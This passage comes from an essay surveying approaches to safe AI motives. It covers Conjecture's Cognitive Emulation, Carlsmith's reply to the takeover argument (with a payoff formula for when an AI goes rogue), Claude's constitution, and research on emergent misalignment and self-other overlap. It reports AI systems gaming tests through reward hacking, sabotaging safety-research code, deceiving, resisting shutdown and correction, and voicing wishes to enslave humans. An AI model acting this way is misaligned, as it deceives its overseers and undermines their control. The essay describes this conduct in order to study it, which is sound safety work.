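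In *Two paths forward*, Byrnes distinguishes two arguments that an AI with human-like motives would be safe. The first is that its designers could predict its behaviour by looking at people, if it were within the human range in every respect. It will not be, since it might have ten times as many simulated neurons as a brain has real ones, and it is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community. Its designers would therefore have to rely on the second argument, which requires a theory of how drives and experience combine to form moral motives. That theory would fill a textbook, and nobody has written it yet. This makes copying people much less appealing, because designers who had the theory could use it to build something less human if that turned out to be safer.

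Human-like drives may not last in a competitive market either. Byrnes expects companies to face pressure to replace generous machines with ruthless ones. A care company, for example, might prefer a robot that never lingers to comfort anyone.

### Reasoning in steps that people can follow

The AI company Conjecture proposed copying how people reason instead of what motivates them. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) aimed at "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". According to *What is Conjecture's research agenda?*, a successful system would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". A conventional chess program may examine millions of positions before choosing a move. But a human player can explain that she moved her bishop to stop a knight from escaping, and a weaker player can check whether she was right.

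The safety of a system like this would come from people being able to follow its reasoning and predict what it could not do, so it would not need to be kind. But even a fraudster's reasoning can be easy to follow, so someone would have to read the system's reasoning and be able to intervene. The displayed steps would also have to be the ones that produced the answer, which is not always true of the reasoning that language models write.

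Conjecture said it would share few technical details because most other developers were racing to build the most powerful and general AIs possible. *A response to Conjecture’s CoEm proposal* objected that outsiders would then have to take any safety properties on trust, as they do with existing models. It added that if a new design succeeded, rivals could copy it without the same caution.

The plan later looked more like ordinary software engineering. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* recommends training language models for specific, predictable tasks, using them sparingly as components, and automating real workflows. Longterm Wiki's list of the company's research includes a December 2024 roadmap for "Cognitive Software". This version is closer to Robbins's advice to put a machine in a well-defined envelope than to an attempt to reproduce a mind. It could help a hospital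 build a reliable system for ordering medicines, but it would be less help in building a general-purpose assistant.

### Safe but strange

If human-like motives are hard to build and might fail anyway, a designer may wonder whether a safe machine needs them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes up this question in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He is answering Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared the same year. He reconstructs their central argument roughly as follows:

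1. Current methods produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high scores in training.
2. The world that such an AI would most want is worthless by human standards.
3. A superintelligent AI could take over the world and create what it wanted.
4. Therefore, if anyone builds a superintelligence by current methods, it will take over and leave a world that is worthless by human standards.

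Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with natural selection, which favoured people who left descendants. People still invented condoms, because evolution had given them desires that led to reproduction in the past without making them want descendants above all else. A model's drives might likewise produce good behaviour in training but quite different behaviour once the model has new options.

Carlsmith doubts the first premise, though he thinks a version of it may be true. Natural selection could not have aimed people at reproductive fitness, because until recently nobody had the concept. A language model learns what people mean by "honesty" early in its training, so later training can target that concept. He also notes that models that had misbehaved were mostly pursuing recognisable goals, such as finishing a task. But a model can understand honesty without caring about it, and he finds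 some of models' written reasoning rather creepy.

Carlsmith's main reply is that the argument concerns the wrong kind of AI. Yudkowsky uses the word *sovereign* for an AI that people could safely allow to shape the whole future without correction. Its values would have to be exactly right, because it would pursue any mistaken value as hard as it could. Carlsmith would build something closer to a *corrigible* AI, which follows instructions and does not resist correction or shutdown. This AI would need to recognise certain actions as forbidden and refuse to take them.

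He compares this with recognising cats. A program can sort photographs reliably even if its idea of a cat differs a little from ours. But if someone asked it to create the most cat-like image possible, that small difference could produce something bizarre.

Carlsmith calls a concept "schmonesty" if it matches honesty throughout training but differs from it elsewhere. Suppose a care robot's version forbids deceiving people but permits deceiving machines. Patients could trust the robot completely. The difference would appear only when the pharmacy replaced its clerk with a computer, and the robot's motive allowed it to send the computer false prescriptions. The safety of a strange motive therefore depends on the situations the machine will face, which the designer may not foresee.

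Human-like motives do not guarantee safety either. Power is useful for almost any long-term goal, so the argument that a machine with strange goals would seize power applies equally to one with admirable goals. People also resist being killed or having their values rewritten. A machine that copied us faithfully would probably resist being shut down or modified, which a corrigible machine must allow.

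Carlsmith describes four features of a machine's motives that affect whether it would *go rogue*, for instance by escaping control or seizing power: how much it wants the power it could gain, how badly it wants to avoid a failed attempt, how averse it is to the act itself, and how satisfied it would be without it. In simplified form, the machine goes rogue if

*pA* − (1 − *p*)*F* − *I* > *S*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *A* is the value of the power, *F* is the cost of failure, *I* is the aversion to the act, and *S* is the value of behaving well.

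The carer with access to her patient's savings illustrates the formula. Suppose stealing them is worth 20 to her, getting caught is worth −10, her aversion to stealing is 5, and leaving the money alone is worth 3. If she has a 10 per cent chance of getting away with it, stealing scores 2 − 9 − 5 = −12, so she leaves the money alone. If her chance rises to 99 per cent, stealing scores 19.8 − 0.1 − 5 = 14.7, and she takes it. A second carer whose aversion is 20 would score −0.3 and still refuse. The two carers behave identically until the chance of success passes 60 per cent, so an observer who sees them behave well under close supervision learns little about what either would do without it.

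A strong aversion can still fail. A machine might obey a rule against lying and find a way to take control without lying. If its designers made the rule too strong, the machine might become so averse to saying anything false that it was useless. Carlsmith also worries about machines that behave well in tests only to avoid correction. He suggests using moderately capable AIs, which would have fewer opportunities to seize power, to help find a safer way to build stronger ones. He still calls the prospect of relying on superintelligent machines with alien motives "extremely scary".

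Human-likeness matters more when a machine has to extend a concept to something new, as the robot had to when the pharmacy installed its computer. Carlsmith's next essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, is about this kind of extension. A designer could therefore care much more about whether a machine reasons about new moral cases as people would on reflection than about whether it feels guilt.

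### Claude's constitution

Carlsmith was about to join Anthropic when he published his essay, and he later helped write the constitution for its Claude models that Anthropic published in January 2026. The constitution describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and the company uses it in training.

Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, and asks Claude to consider what a highly ethical and competent professional would do in its position. It gives two reasons for wanting Claude to have values of its own. One is that a model that had learned only to obey would have no values to guide it if it stopped obeying. The other is that people have long experience with human-like minds and hardly any with alien ones, so Anthropic is wary of making Claude less human-like than necessary.

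Another reason is that training a model to follow a narrow rule can also affect its broader character. Suppose a company trained a model to always recommend professional help when someone mentioned a painful subject, even when this didn't help the person. The model might learn both the rule and that it is the sort of assistant that puts protecting itself ahead of helping people.

Elsewhere the constitution deliberately departs from ordinary human norms. Many people think it is fine to say they love a present they dislike, but Claude should not tell even white lies. A robot that followed this standard could not tell the confused widower that his wife was not at home. It could show him photographs of her or ask about their wedding, since Claude may choose what to emphasise as long as it does not mislead. Anthropic wants a higher standard partly because people will increasingly depend on what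 AIs tell them. If a model habitually told white lies, it would affect everyone who uses it rather than a single friendship.

Claude is also supposed to give very high priority to not undermining people's ability to correct AI systems. It may object and may refuse to help with something it thinks wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape. Anthropic asks Claude to rule out, for now, reporting serious wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, although the company accepts that an exemplary professional might do so. Its reasons are that it does not yet trust Claude's judgement enough and that society has no established way of handling such reports from an AI.

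A few of the constitution's prohibitions, such as the one on helping to make biological weapons, are absolute. Carlsmith had guessed in his essay that absolute prohibitions were generally a bad idea, partly because two of them can conflict. He acknowledged that such conflicts don't arise if some safe action is always available. The constitution's absolute prohibitions apply only to Claude's own actions, so Claude can obey them all by refusing.

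Anthropic therefore copies human character selectively. It wants its models to have something like a good person's care and practical judgement, without her white lies or her right to resist having her values changed. This combination may be hard to maintain. A model that learned honesty and courage from stories about people might also learn that brave people disobey when they are sure they are right. Anthropic's constitution can specify honesty and courage without that disobedience, but only experiments can show whether training separates them.

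### A narrow lesson that spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan, Niels Warncke and colleagues found an unexpected link between traits. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and didn't mention it. The examples contained nothing about ethics or the future of humanity.

The researchers then asked the model about other subjects. On eight questions they had selected, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some of the misaligned answers said that AIs should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice to a user who was only bored. Another model scored the answers, so the exact percentage depends partly on its judgement, but many of the answers were plainly appalling.

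In a comparison set of training examples, users said they needed insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant supplied the same flawed code, but the trained model did not become broadly misaligned. Learning to write bad code was therefore not enough to cause the misalignment, which seems to have depended on what the code implied about an assistant that would give it to somebody who had not asked for it.

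Later work supports this interpretation. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a pattern of activity inside a model that was associated with morally dubious characters. The model's answers got worse when the researchers strengthened this pattern and improved when they weakened it. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to restore it.

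Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied a more realistic cause of misalignment in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Their model learned to pass the tests on programming tasks by cheating. It then behaved badly in other ways, and in one evaluation it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12 per cent of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it kept cheating, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Similarly, a poker player who bluffs all evening does not usually conclude that she is a liar, because everyone at the table has agreed to bluffing.

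These findings give some support to copying human character. If traits are linked, a developer who teaches a model to be honest in a few situations may make it more honest in others. But the same links make training mistakes more dangerous, because one bad lesson can affect behavior the developer never thought to test.

The resemblance to human character is also incomplete. Many people behave badly in one part of life but well in others, and a nurse who cheats on her taxes may never neglect a patient. The trained models sometimes behaved more like fictional villains, who hide flaws in their work and also want to rule the world. They may have learned that combination from human writing without learning how real people combine good and bad traits. A developer who wants a model to have a person's character should therefore check what kind of person it has learned to resemble and whether real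 people are like that.

### An imitation of empathy

One feature of empathy is that some of the same brain regions respond when people feel pain and when they see somebody else in pain. Earlier research had found more of this overlap in people who had donated a kidney to a stranger. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Marc Carauleanu, Michael Vaiana, Judd Rosenblatt and colleagues asked whether increasing a similar overlap inside language models would make them less deceptive.

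They wrote pairs of prompts that were nearly the same, except that one concerned the model itself and the other concerned somebody else. They then adjusted the model so that its internal activity was more alike for the two prompts. In simplified form, the training reduced

‖*a*(self) − *a*(other)‖²,

where *a* is the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at one stage of its processing. Nothing in this quantity mentions honesty.

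To test the models, the researchers described a house with a valuable object in one room and a cheap one in another. A burglar with time to search only one room asks the model which one to search. The model has a reason to protect the valuable object, and the researchers counted it as deceptive if it sent him to the room with the cheap object.

| Model | Deceptive answers before training | Deceptive answers after training |
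|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 9.3% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 2.7% |

The researchers reported little or no loss of general ability. The reductions are large and, strikingly, the method worked without any examples of honest answers. But most people would think it right to mislead a burglar about where the jewellery is, and few would call someone more caring for telling him the truth. The test measures the strict honesty that Anthropic wants from Claude, which is useful but not the same as good character.

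A less flattering explanation for the result is that training may have blurred the difference between "Where should he look?" and "Where would you look?" The model might then name the room with the valuable object because that is where it would go itself. The answer would be true, but it would come from confusing the two questions. A nurse with empathy shares some of her patient's distress but knows which of them is ill. A nurse who lost track of that might offer the patient whatever she would want for herself.

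A better test of empathy would use cases where caring about people and treating them as copies of oneself lead to different actions. For example, a robot nurse might want its own faults explained in full, while its patient has asked not to hear her prognosis until her daughter arrives. If training for overlap made the robot more likely to respect her request, it would have captured something important about empathy. If the robot instead told her everything at once, the training would have made it more honest but worse at caring for her.
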